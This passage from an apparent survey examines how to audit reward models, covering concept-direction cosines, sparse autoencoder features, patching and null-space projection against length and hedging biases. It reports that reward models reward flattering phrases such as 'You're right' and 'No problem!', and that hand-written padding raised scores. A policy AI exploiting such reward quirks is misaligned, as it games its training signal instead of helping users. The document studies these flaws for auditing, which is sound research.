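On Skywork, the reward rises along a nearly straight line as α grows. Nadaf considers this a strong signal that the model represents the concept as a linear direction. But the appendix explains that the library adds the vector at a chosen layer, which is the last one by default. Only a normalisation step and the linear head come after it. Adding αv just before a linear head changes the reward by

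α (w·v) = α ‖w‖ cos(w, v).

This is a straight line for every vector v, including a random one, and its slope is the cosine times the same constant. The Skywork ratios of slope to cosine are nearly constant, between 2.82 and 2.95. The normalisation step and low-precision arithmetic could account for the small variation. The slopes therefore provide almost no information beyond the cosines. Adding the vector at an earlier layer would be a more informative test, because the later layers could then amplify or cancel it.

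On ArmoRM, the ratio varies by more than a factor of two. The library computes the cosine with the plain average of the model's 19 reward directions, while the slope depends on the gate's weights for the prompt. Nadaf concludes from the small cosines that ArmoRM's reward doesn't align cleanly with any single concept, but the average may be the wrong direction to compare with. The cosines could be larger for the weighted combination that applies to a particular prompt.

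### Opposites that both come out positive

Confidence and hedging are opposites, so a model that rewards one should penalise the other. On Skywork both cosines are positive and nearly equal, at 0.261 and 0.245. Several of the concept results also conflict with behavioural tests in the same paper. These tests score pairs of answers written to isolate one bias, such as the same content at normal length and at three to four times the length. Nadaf reports the results as Cohen's d, the average reward gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps, with positive values when the model prefers the biased answer:

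| Concept and matching bias test | Skywork cosine | Skywork d | ArmoRM cosine | ArmoRM d | Pairs in the bias test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity; length | 0.323 | −1.13 | −0.052 | −0.02 | 3 |
| Confidence; confident tone | 0.261 | −2.08 | 0.062 | 2.40 | 2 |
| Agreement; sycophancy | 0.340 | −5.82 | 0.074 | −11.92 | 2 |

On Skywork, all three have opposite signs. A cosine has the sign of the average reward gap on the pairs that produced it (apart from the effect of the normalisation step), so the conflict is between two sets of pairs, not between the model's geometry and its behaviour. Verbose answers scored higher in the set for verbosity, while longer answers scored lower in the set for length.

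Nadaf suggests that Skywork rewards agreeing with a user who is right and penalises flattering agreement with one who is wrong. That is plausible, since the sycophancy test uses false claims, but it doesn't explain how confidence and hedging can both be positive.

A component that all the contrast pairs share would explain it. Suppose the embedding has two coordinates, one for confident tone and one for polish, and w = (−0.2, 1), so the model slightly penalises confidence and strongly rewards polish. Suppose also that whoever wrote the pairs took more care over the example that displays the concept. The confidence pairs then differ by (1, 1) on average and the hedging pairs by (−1, 1). The cosines with w are

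- confidence: (−0.2 + 1) / (1.02 × 1.41) = 0.55
- hedging: (0.2 + 1) / (1.02 × 1.41) = 0.83

Both are positive because the model rewards polish, even though it penalises confidence. Subtracting one difference from the other cancels the polish and leaves (2, 0), whose inner product with w is −0.4.

For Skywork, the same subtraction gives 0.261 − 0.245 = 0.016. Dividing this by the length of the difference between the two unit vectors gives a cosine below 0.04, unless the two directions are almost identical. For comparison, the cosine between w and a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.016. So if the shared component is equally strong in both directions, these pairs provide little evidence that Skywork rewards one tone more than the other.

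The other concepts may have the same problem. All six Skywork cosines lie within 0.05 of their average, 0.29, as they would if a shared component accounted for most of each cosine. Nadaf says the directions come from contrastive preference pairs. If the examples with the named property were also the better answers, the shared component would be quality. Four other directions in the paper, for broad dimensions such as safety and correctness, have cosines of 0.534 to 0.917 with each other on Skywork, so they have a lot in common.

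Researchers have found similar mixtures in language models. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) describes directions for mathematical concepts that shared a baseline of generic mathematics. When the researchers added these directions strongly enough, 94% of the words the model wrote were connectives such as "So", "Therefore" and "Let". Neither random directions nor the direction for mathematics in general had this effect. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026), one difference-of-means direction produced text on subjects as different as immune signalling and the fuel consumption of cars in heavy traffic.

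### Matched pairs and control concepts

The best protection is to match the pairs closely. Fein and colleagues' hedging template keeps the question and answer the same within each pair, so the two versions are unlikely to differ in quality. But all the hedged answers open with the same words, so the direction may represent that phrase rather than hedging in general. An auditor can build the direction from several phrasings and check it on others.

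Matching pairs on length alone isn't enough. Liu and colleagues matched their legal pairs on length, but their directions for flaws still had an average cosine of 0.40 with a style direction, built by contrasting long sound answers with short ones. In the matched pairs, this style direction correlated only weakly with length (0.20), so it probably also reflects polish, vocabulary or a confident tone. Some of the overlap may also come from their selection of pairs that the model got wrong.

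Larger tests with matched pairs produced different results from those in the Skywork column. Fein and colleagues found that several recent reward models penalise verbosity enough to score a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one, while an older model based on DeBERTa favours verbose answers. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. When the correct answer contained a hedge, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The Skywork models in these tests are from a later generation than the one Nadaf examined, so the results don't directly contradict the positive cosine for hedging.

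Control concepts can reveal a shared component that matching has missed. An auditor can build a direction from pairs that differ only in British and American spelling, which should hardly affect the reward. If its cosine is also near 0.29, the contrast pairs are at fault. Opposites and concepts of the same kind are also useful controls. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes an audit of language models that arranges 24 concepts in matched pairs, such as Paris with Tokyo and freedom with justice. Each concept has its own target words and control words, so an auditor can separate a specific effect from a general one.

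Another remedy is to subtract the average of all the concept directions from each one. On Skywork, agreement and verbosity would then have a positive inner product with w, and confidence and hedging a negative one. But the centred values always add up to zero, so they show only how strongly the model rewards each concept relative to the average for the set. A concept that the model rewards could have a negative value because it falls below that average.

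### Random directions and sample sizes

Random directions are a common control, but they are so easy to beat that beating them doesn't show whether a direction is clean or contaminated. By this standard, Skywork's cosines are 15 to 22 standard deviations from zero, and even ArmoRM's 0.080 is five. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) applies a similar control to 472 combinations of concept and language model. Removing the concept direction reduced the separation between the two groups of texts by 66.3% on average, and in every case it reduced the separation more than removing any of the ten random directions did.

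A harder control keeps the auditor's pairs but randomly swaps which response in each pair counts as having the property. Repeating this many times shows how large a cosine or reward gap could arise from these pairs by chance. The control can't detect a shared component, since swapping removes that along with the concept, but it accounts for the number of pairs. With two pairs there are only four ways to assign the labels, so a two-sided test can't give a p-value below 0.5. The minimum is 0.25 with three pairs and 0.03 with six. None of the behavioural results in the table above could therefore reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

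The size of Cohen's d is also misleading with so few pairs. Two pairs with reward gaps of −3.0 and −3.5 give a d of −9.2, and so do two pairs with gaps of −0.030 and −0.035. A value such as ArmoRM's −11.92 for sycophancy therefore means that the two gaps were nearly equal, not that they were large. The test for repetition used a single pair and returned infinity. Nadaf calls the built-in tests diagnostic rather than statistical and recommends at least 30 pairs for each bias, with confidence intervals. With 30 pairs, a t-test would detect an average gap of half a standard deviation about three times in four.

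Even 20 matched pairs can be too few to determine the sign. Liu and colleagues tested a category that removes words such as "likely" and "generally" from legal answers, using the same Skywork model as Nadaf. On the 20 pairs used to build the direction, the model scored the version without hedges higher 12 times, and the cosine for removing hedges was +0.096. These results suggest that the model penalises hedging, contrary to the concept table. But on the 70 test pairs, the model scored the hedged version higher 44 times.

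## Listing rewarded features with sparse autoencoders

An auditor can use the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder to find rewarded properties they would not have thought to test. The auditor calculates how much each dictionary direction adds to the reward and tries to name those with large effects.

### From features to a score

A sparse autoencoder approximates the last hidden state h by ĥ, the sum of the dictionary directions d_i weighted by their activations f_i, plus a constant vector. If e is the reconstruction error, h − ĥ, the reward from a linear head is

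r = f_1 (w·d_1) + f_2 (w·d_2) + … + c + w·e,

where c is the same for every response. The equation is exact as long as it includes the last term. The version in Nadaf's library leaves that term out, which makes the sum an approximation.

Suppose three features are active on the two answers about combining medicines:

| Feature | Reward per unit | Chosen: activation | Chosen: contribution | Rejected: activation | Rejected: contribution |
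|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety caveat | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bulleted list | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Apology | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Constant | | | 0.1 | | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 1.7 | | 0.3 |

The apology has the largest effect per unit, but the caveat contributes three times as much to the gap between the answers. An auditor should therefore rank features by their contributions on real responses, not by w·d_i alone.

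The table predicts a gap of 1.4. Suppose the reward model actually gives the chosen answer 1.9 and the rejected one 1.3, a gap of 0.6. The remainder w·e is then 0.2 for the chosen answer and 1.0 for the rejected one, so something outside the dictionary adds 0.8 more to the rejected answer's reward. Without its caveat, the chosen answer would lose, with a reward of 0.7 against 1.3, although the table predicts that it would win with 0.5 against 0.3.

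A small reconstruction error does not rule this out. Autoencoder training normally counts errors in all directions equally, whereas the reward depends on only one. If the component along w makes up 1% of the hidden state's squared length, an autoencoder could lose all of it and still reconstruct the other 99%. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, add a penalty for errors along w:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (w·h − w·ĥ)².

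They used it on a reward network they had inferred from the responses of an already trained policy, so their features describe that network rather than the original reward model. An auditor with an ordinary autoencoder can at least measure the problem by computing rewards from ĥ on new pairs and comparing the reward gaps with the real ones.

The formula also requires a dictionary for the last layer. To measure the effect of a feature from an earlier layer, the auditor has to remove it and run the rest of the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes a way to do this in language models by setting the selected activations to zero, decoding the result and adding the original reconstruction error back, so that nothing else changes. As a control, the researchers remove the same number of other features with similar frequency and strength. Removing the selected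 features lowered accuracy by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points across all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder type.

### First experiments on small language models

The earliest work in this line studied trained policies, not reward models. In the first experiments, described in a blog post, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues trained small Pythia language models to use words with high scores in VADER, a list of words that people had rated from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). The researchers had written the reward themselves, so they knew what the models were supposed to learn. They trained two autoencoders of different sizes on each of the layers that had changed most, and kept the directions that appeared in both.

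GPT-4 then read texts marked with each feature's activations and wrote a description of the feature. It used that description to predict the activations, and the description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

GPT-4's descriptions of the features still depended on the texts it was shown. In an experiment that rewarded positive sentiment, 21 of 50 descriptions for the fine-tuned Pythia-70m mentioned opinions or reviews of films. For the original model, 13 descriptions concerned sentiment in film reviews, which the researchers thought highly improbable for a general language model. They attributed this to their sample, which consisted entirely of film reviews. A feature for negative opinions of any kind looks the same there as a feature for negative opinions of films.

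The full paper, *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023), defines a learned feedback pattern as an activation pattern that a model acquires during RLHF and that improves its performance on the training task. The researchers fitted a probe to the autoencoders' outputs from five layers to predict each word's VADER score. In the best of three models, Pythia-160m, the rank correlation with the true scores was 0.093, so the probe put only about 55% of word pairs in the right order. It was better at telling positive words from negative ones, correctly classifying 82% of the positive words and 91% of the negative words.

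The paper also tests whether the named features matter by setting to zero those whose descriptions GPT-4 judged to fit the training task. The average reward of the models' completions fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in Pythia-70m and from 1.95 to 1.69 in Pythia-160m, and stayed at 1.43 in GPT-Neo-125m. A fitting description therefore did not guarantee a large effect. Without a control like the one with equally active features, we can't tell whether even the small drops were specific to these features.

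### Removing features from a preference model

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the method to a reward model with about 7 billion parameters. The model was built on the language model GPT-J and trained on data from Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. They trained autoencoders with 32,000 features each on layers 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20.

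Removing 32,000 features one at a time would have taken a lot of compute, so they first used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each removal from gradients. They then removed the 300 features with the largest estimates and recorded the change in reward. Riggs named features by reading the examples where removal had changed the reward most, and tested the names by writing new responses. This is stricter than naming a feature from the texts that activate it, because it starts from a measured effect on the reward and tests a prediction about new text.

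The features that lowered the reward included ones for "I don't know", repeated text and parts of web addresses. Removing the "I don't know" feature raised the reward of one response from 4.79 to 6.02. The features that raised the reward included ones for answering thanks with "No problem!" and for admitting a mistake and telling the user "You're right". Others seemed to track correct grammar and staying on topic.

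Riggs used these features to write high-scoring responses by hand. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" before and after "France's capital is Paris" raised the reward, though the answer was already correct and complete. Conceding that the user was right also raised the reward on questions about France, *Huckleberry Finn*, the largest mammal and the number of planets. This is good evidence that the reward model responded to these phrases. However, all the test prompts were short, and the features came from the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward gaps, out of about 155,000.

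Removing four features related to thanks lowered the reward of the padded answer a lot, but in most versions not to the level of the plain one, so these features did not explain the whole effect. One reason is feature splitting, in which an autoencoder spreads one concept over several directions. The penalty for repetition came partly from a feature for the repeated text and partly from another for the punctuation after it. Web addresses had separate features for "https", slashes, dots and endings such as "com", and removing the top five still left a gap. Splitting distorts a ranking of single features because a penalty of 3 shared equally by five features appears as five penalties of 0.6, and each of the five then ranks below a single feature with a penalty of 1.

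Whether a token depends on a particular feature can also vary between dictionaries. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) tested features for single words or word fragments in six language models, using three families of autoencoder. Removing a feature lowered its token's score, but a token could depend on its feature in one family while its feature in another was redundant. An auditor who switches dictionaries therefore has to repeat the removal tests.

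Some of Riggs's attempts failed. Features for famous names and film titles did not lead to high-scoring responses, and the dictionaries for later layers were less interpretable and reconstructed the hidden states poorly. A reader of the post asked whether one could find the same phrases by reading high-scoring responses. Riggs replied that features help to isolate an effect, because an edit can change other things by accident. For example, someone who shortens an answer may remove the final full stop, which this model also rewards. Riggs's argument is reasonable, but the post does not compare the two methods.

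### Choosing features by contrast

In *SAFER*, Li, Shi and colleagues (July 2025) looked for features related to safety. They trained reward models from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models on about 102,000 preference pairs. Their autoencoder sits three quarters of the way through the network and has 16,384 features, of which it keeps the 64 most active. They trained it first on general web text and then on the final token of each sentence in the preference data, where they expected to find a summary of the sentence.

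They scored each feature by how much more active it was on chosen responses than on rejected ones:

s_i = (A_i⁺ − A_i⁻) / (A_i⁺ + A_i⁻ + C),

where A_i⁺ and A_i⁻ are the feature's total activations on the two sets and C is a constant that reduces the scores of rarely active features. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the top-ranked features were to safety, from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept 32 features with a rating of 5. On a random sample of 100 features, GPT-4o gave the same rating as human annotators more than 80% of the time.

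A high rating means that a feature concerns safety, but the feature need not represent safe behaviour. Feature 1472 has the highest score, s = 0.59, so its total activation on chosen responses was at least 3.9 times that on rejected ones. Yet GPT-4o describes it as capturing content that promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Perhaps it activates when a refusal mentions the harm in question. Feature 11702 has a description about avoiding harm and promoting respect, but Li and colleagues list it among the features of unsafe behaviour. In one of its examples, the rejected response refuses to explain a move in a video game, so the feature may partly represent needless refusals.

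The contrast score also uses only the labels and activations, and never the reward. To test the features, Li and colleagues changed the training data. They scored every pair by how much more its chosen response activated the safe features, and its rejected response the unsafe ones. Then they reversed the labels of the highest-scoring 5% of pairs and trained new reward models. RewardBench accuracy was as follows:

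| Pairs with reversed labels | 1B: safety | 1B: chat | 3B: safety | 3B: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Random 5% | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| 5% selected by reward gap | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| 5% selected by safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Selecting by features reduced safety accuracy the most and left chat accuracy intact. Conversely, removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised safety accuracy to 94.2 and 96.5.

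These results show that the features can help identify the pairs that teach a model about safety. The results are weaker evidence about why the original reward model gives the scores it does. A text classifier trained to recognise refusals might have picked many of the same pairs, but the experiment didn't include one as a baseline. Li and colleagues say the natural test, changing a feature's activation inside the reward model, remains to be explored.

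Selecting features by contrast can also pick out the wrong property. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward pieces of reasoning, using a dictionary of 16,384 features for layer 22 of Llama 3.1 8B. The features that separated the two groups mostly tracked whether the solution was complete, not how good the reasoning was. The high-reward texts were also longer. SAFER uses GPT-4o to filter out features on unrelated topics, but this filter cannot detect such a confound if the feature's examples all concern safety.

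### Computing the reward from the features

The next model, from August 2025, removes the reconstruction error altogether. In SARM, which Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) present in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, the reward is a weighted sum of the features' activations:

r = f_1 a_1 + f_2 a_2 + …,

where training learns the weights a_i directly. The head never receives the hidden state, so it can't use anything that the dictionary leaves out.

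To build SARM, the researchers trained an autoencoder on the middle-layer activations of a Llama 3 model at the ends of sentences in general web text. The version based on the 8-billion-parameter model has 65,536 features and keeps the 192 most active. They then discarded the upper half of the network, froze the autoencoder's encoder, and trained the lower layers and the weights a_i on 80,000 preference pairs. Because the layers below the encoder change in training, a feature may no longer respond to the text that activated it before. The researchers avoided outdated names by naming the features after this training, but they did not test whether the features stayed as interpretable as before.

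They took the single feature with the largest difference in activation between chosen and rejected responses in the safety part of RewardBench 2, and multiplied its weight by a constant. Rewards rose on a safety dataset and hardly changed on an unrelated one. Multiplying the weight a_i by k always changes the reward by exactly (k − 1) f_i a_i, so this result shows only that the feature is active mainly on safety-related text. It doesn't show that preferences changed, because if the rewards of safe and unsafe responses rise by the same amount, every comparison between them stays the same. Accuracy on safety pairs before and after the change would be more informative.

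SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2 with only about 4 billion parameters, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 72.3 and the Skywork model at 71.8. An interpretable design therefore need not reduce accuracy. The researchers go further and take the benchmark as evidence that the interpretable features are responsible for the score. When they replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4. Training the autoencoder on all tokens instead of sentence endings gave 71.5.

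The drop to 68.4 shows that pretraining the encoder helps, but features can be useful without being ones that people can name. Even the version with the random layer scored higher than ArmoRM's 66.5. In a smaller SARM based on a 3-billion-parameter model, the number of active features also had little effect on the score, though an explanation with 48 terms is much easier to check than one with 240. The score was 62.0 with 48 active features, 62.5 with 144 and 62.9 with 240. The encoder's position in the network mattered far more, with scores of 36.2 at layer 7, 53.6 at layer 10 and 62.5 at layer 14.

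### Names that fit the top examples

GPT-4o named SARM's features after reading the contexts that activated each one on RM-Bench. It wrote a short explanation of each feature and rated the consistency of the examples from 1 to 5. Unlike the earlier work on Pythia, SARM's procedure did not include a second step of predicting activations from the explanation.

The published examples show why that step matters. Feature 60427, "Ethical considerations", has a positive weight, but one of its three contexts is a routine offer to answer further questions, which would fit a politeness feature better. Feature 13950, "Derogatory and offensive", has a negative weight, and its contexts include a mild joke set in a bar. Feature 58353, "Calculations and programming", and feature 5500, "General advice", share a context, a sentence on how an approach makes code reusable and easier to maintain. Both may respond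 to sentences that sum up the benefits of something. GPT-4o's output for feature 58353 nonetheless lists "no significant deviations" from the pattern.

For an audit, such a mistake is worse than leaving the feature unnamed. Someone who read that the model rewards ethical considerations would be reassured, but a policy could easily exploit a reward for polite closing remarks. A better test is to write new pairs of texts that differ only in the named property and check whether the feature separates them. For feature 60427, these could be answers with and without an ethical point, all ending in the same polite offer.

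Training can also improve the names. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains a model to explain the features in a dictionary at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. A version trained only to imitate existing labels did worst on every measure. The researchers then used the features' activations to judge which of its explanations were better, and trained it on those preferences. Two rounds of this process improved all the scores.

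### Borrowed dictionaries

Nadaf estimates that training a dictionary for a single layer of an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes 8 to 24 hours on one high-end processor. Public collections already contain dictionaries for popular language models, so an auditor might want to reuse them on reward models built from those models.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested in *SteerRM* whether dictionaries trained on the base model Llama 3.1 8B could reconstruct the hidden states of reward models, as part of a method for suppressing features that respond to formatting. In layers 0 to 9 the reconstruction was good, though replacing the hidden states with it still changed the rewards by 0.65 to 1.14 units. Above layer 9 the error grew by orders of magnitude, and the change in reward became erratic. The researchers think preference training altered the upper layers most. The reward formula needs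 a dictionary for the last layer, where those from a base model are least reliable, so an auditor who wants to list what w rewards will probably have to train one on the reward model itself.

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (November 2025) avoided the mismatch by leaving the language model unchanged. They used public dictionaries for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B and layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. The dictionaries for the 2B and Llama models came from versions without instruction training. For each task, they selected 128 features that were active more often on chosen than rejected responses, and 128 with the opposite tendency. They then projected the last token's hidden state onto these 256 feature directions and trained a small network to turn the projections into a score.

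*SparseRM* uses the dictionary's directions but not its sparse activations, and its reward head is nonlinear, so a feature has no fixed reward per unit. With Gemma 2 9B, the accuracy of different inputs to the head was:

| Input to the reward head | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of the selected features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Projections onto random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
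| Projections onto the selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

The selected directions beat random ones by 1.4 to 2.9 points. The gap is small, as it was with principal components, because a few hundred projections of any kind preserve much of the information in a hidden state. The sparse activations, which a person could interpret most easily, did about as well as random directions.

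The researchers base their case for sparse features more on later training. They used each reward model to filter responses from a language model, then trained that model on the remaining pairs. SparseRM improved results by 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3 points on the three tasks compared with a head that used the whole hidden state. They attribute this to features that are more stable when the responses change. Such stability would be valuable, but the gains are small and come from the best of five training rounds. The experiments measure accuracy and the quality of the trained language model, not what the 256 directions represent, so they offer little support for calling SparseRM interpretable.

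### Whether a few features carry most of the reward

A list of features is most useful if it is short. In April 2026, Nadaf proposed two tests of whether a short list is enough: whether a few values of w·d_i are much larger than the rest, and whether a few features account for most of the variation in reward on new responses. Nadaf had not run either test, and none of the other researchers discussed here had run either one on an ordinary reward model.

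Some of their results bear on the question indirectly. SARM loses little accuracy with only 48 active features per response, but the 48 can differ between responses, so the full list could still run to thousands. SparseRM's accuracy fell with fewer than 128 features of each kind and hardly improved with more. But those features predict labels on one narrow task and do not explain an existing model's scores. Riggs and Brinkmann's unexplained gaps suggest that even a simple phrase can affect the reward through more features than an auditor finds in a few hours.

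To run the second test, an auditor could rank features on one set of preference pairs and use the top k to predict reward gaps on another. The prediction should include the features' joint effect, because large contributions can cancel. If one feature adds 3 whenever another subtracts 3, both look important, but together they don't change the reward. Comparing rankings from several dictionaries would show how much the ranking depends on feature splitting.

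A dictionary could pass this test without showing what the reward model values. The direction w explains all of the reward by itself, so a single feature with a direction close to w would be enough to pass. Its top examples would be the responses with the highest scores, and a language model would probably name it something like "helpful, well-written answers". The penalty that Beigi and colleagues add could encourage such a feature, since storing the reward in one direction is an easy way to preserve it. An auditor should therefore report each leading feature's cosine similarity with w, and treat a feature that nearly matches w as a copy of the score that still needs explaining.

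## Checking that a direction changes the reward

A direction or feature that aligns with w contributes to the score, but its contribution can differ a lot from its effect, which an auditor can measure only by intervening. Nadaf ranked the layers of two reward models by contribution and by effect, and the rankings did not match.

### Contribution and effect

Each layer of a model such as Skywork has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token's vector separately. Both components add their outputs to the hidden state, so the last hidden state is the token's initial embedding plus 64 outputs, two from each of the 32 layers. Leaving aside the final normalisation, each component's contribution to the reward is the inner product of its output with w. Researchers call this calculation attribution.

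Attribution counts only what a component writes along w. Suppose an early MLP detects a caveat and writes 1 unit in a direction perpendicular to w, and a late MLP reads that unit and writes 5 units along w. Attribution gives the early MLP 0 and the late MLP 5, although deleting either would lower the reward by 5.

Nadaf computed contributions for 200 preference pairs in each of three categories. On Skywork, the largest almost always came from the last three MLPs. Activation patching from the rejected response into the chosen one had its largest effects at other components. On a helpfulness pair, the largest contributions were 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91, all from the last three MLPs, while the largest patching effects were 30.31 and 11.53 for the first two MLPs and 6.09 for the first attention block. On a correctness pair, attention blocks in the middle of the network had the largest effects. The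 rank correlation between contribution and patching effect over the 64 components averaged −0.256 on Skywork and −0.027 on ArmoRM.

Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy, arguing that other paths compensate for a missing late MLP but nothing can replace the early layers. Redundancy can't explain the result for the last MLP, because only the normalisation and the head come after it. The mismatch may owe more to how the library copies outputs, which is position by position from the start of the text until the shorter sequence ends. If the rejected response is shorter, the final token of the chosen response keeps its own output, so patching the last MLP cannot change the reward. In early layers, the patch combines the words of one response with outputs computed from the words of another. The patch probably garbled the text, since an effect of 30.31 is nearly five times the average reward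 gap of 6.4 between chosen and rejected helpfulness responses.

The correlations also come from a single pair per category, because patching all 64 components takes about half an hour. They concern layers rather than concept directions. They are a good reason for an auditor to test a direction by intervention, but they don't show that cosines with w are misleading.

Deleting a component can also understate its effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer from a language model increased the effect of another. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), rescaling by the final normalisation made up for an average of around 30% of a removed attention head's direct effect. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such compensation is already present in the intact network. They varied the strength of a true-or-false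 signal in one or two neurons of four language models. Of the 81 later directions they selected, 52 opposed the signal in proportion to its strength. If a component adds 5 to an output and a later component responds by subtracting 2, deleting the first removes both changes, and the output falls by only 3.

### Removing a direction from the last hidden state

Null-space projection, as Fein and colleagues use it, avoids this complication by acting after the last layer, where nothing can compensate. It replaces the hidden state h with

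h′ = h − α (p·h) p,

where p is a concept direction of length 1, built from averages as before, and α is the strength. At α = 1, the component along p disappears completely. To remove several directions, the researchers first make them perpendicular to one another and then subtract the component along each.

If h = (2, 1), p = (0.6, 0.8), w = (1, 1) and α = 1, with no constant term, the original reward is 3. The component of h along p is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting it gives h′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which lowers the reward to 0.2.

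Editing w has the same result. Rearranging the formula gives

w·h′ = w·h − α (p·h)(w·p) = (w − α (w·p) p)·h.

Here w·p = 1.4, so the edited weights are (1, 1) − 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, −0.12). Their inner product with the original h is 0.32 − 0.12 = 0.2. For a linear head, projection at the last layer is therefore equivalent to changing the reward direction and leaving the rest of the network the same.

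If w·p is zero, the projection changes no reward, even if the embedding clearly encodes the property. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for several measures of reliance, including the effect of deleting the component or swapping it with another example's. For a linear readout, each measure is zero exactly when the weights are perpendicular to the concept direction, provided the inputs vary along that direction.

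A direction p should be tested on new responses, where removing it from the reward weights w should shrink the bias while the model still scores better answers higher. A change in reward is not enough evidence, because removing any direction for which w·p is not zero changes rewards, even if the direction is random. The examples used to build p can't provide the evidence either, because full removal always makes the two groups' average rewards equal on them. This happens because p points from one group's average to the other's, and the edited weights are perpendicular to p.

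The size of the correction also depends on the embedding's coordinates, which are arbitrary. If we stretch the second coordinate of the example tenfold and divide its weight by ten, the reward before projection is still 3, but removing the same concept direction leaves 1.23 instead of 0.2. With two coordinates, this rescaling changes only the scale of the edited reward, but with more it can also change the ranking of responses.

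### A direction for each bias

Fein and colleagues published their study in March 2026 and presented it at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They tested three second-generation Skywork models, built on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B, along with a model from the research institute AllenAI, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, and an older one based on DeBERTa. The questions came mainly from four sets covering school mathematics, academic subjects, general knowledge and reasoning. The length and hedging directions are the ones described earlier, and the others came from these contrasts:

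| Bias | Response with the property | Response without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Answer labelled with one confidence level | Same answer with another level |
| Position | Correct option in a given place in the list | Correct option elsewhere in the list |
| Agreement | The answer the user suggested | A different answer |

### Length

The length test asks how often a model scores a correct mathematics solution above an incorrect one. The incorrect solutions averaged 184 words, close to the concise correct ones. An unbiased model would be equally accurate whether the correct solution was concise or verbose. The percentages before and after removing the length direction were:

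| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa's 83.7% came from preferring longer text. With the direction removed, the model did no better than chance on either kind of solution. Fein and colleagues attribute the four newer models' penalty on verbose solutions to training data curated to remove the preference for length. Removing the direction closed most of the gap in three of these models, but only about a quarter of it in the Llama-based Skywork model.

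Fein and colleagues then applied the same directions to RewardBench 2, which has much more varied prompts. DeBERTa's rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067, which is strong evidence that a direction built from mathematics solutions captured length more generally. But the AllenAI model's correlation rose from 0.369 to 0.441. Because it was already positive, the increase moved the model further from neutrality on this benchmark, although the researchers interpret such increases as undoing an excessive penalty on length.

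Correlations over a whole benchmark partly reflect differences between prompts, which don't matter when a reward model chooses among responses to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues tested this by having each model pick the best of 64 responses to prompts from AlpacaEval. They built new directions for these open-ended prompts from the longest and shortest responses. The average size of the correlation between reward and length within each prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Another method, which adjusts rewards using a curve fitted to length over all prompts, nearly eliminated the overall correlation but left a correlation of 0.12 within prompts.

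For four of the models, the responses chosen after removal had length-adjusted win rates of 51.5% to 54.4% against the original choices. For AllenAI's model, the rate was 46.2%. In the same kind of test on mathematics, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The whole gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the other four models changed by at most 0.2 points. Projection therefore made the newer models less sensitive to length without making them noticeably better at choosing correct solutions.

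### Hedging and stated confidence

Removing the hedging direction had a larger effect on the newer models. Before removal, the accuracy penalty for hedging a correct answer was 9.4 points for DeBERTa and 22.6 to 30.6 points for the others. Afterward, it ranged from −3.6 to 1.8 points.

Before the projection, the Llama-based Skywork model scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged one on 99.7% of the academic questions it could answer and 98.6% of those it got wrong. After the projection removed the direction, the figures were 65.4% and 33.7%. The network evidently contained some information about whether it could answer a question, but a general bias against hedging had hidden it.

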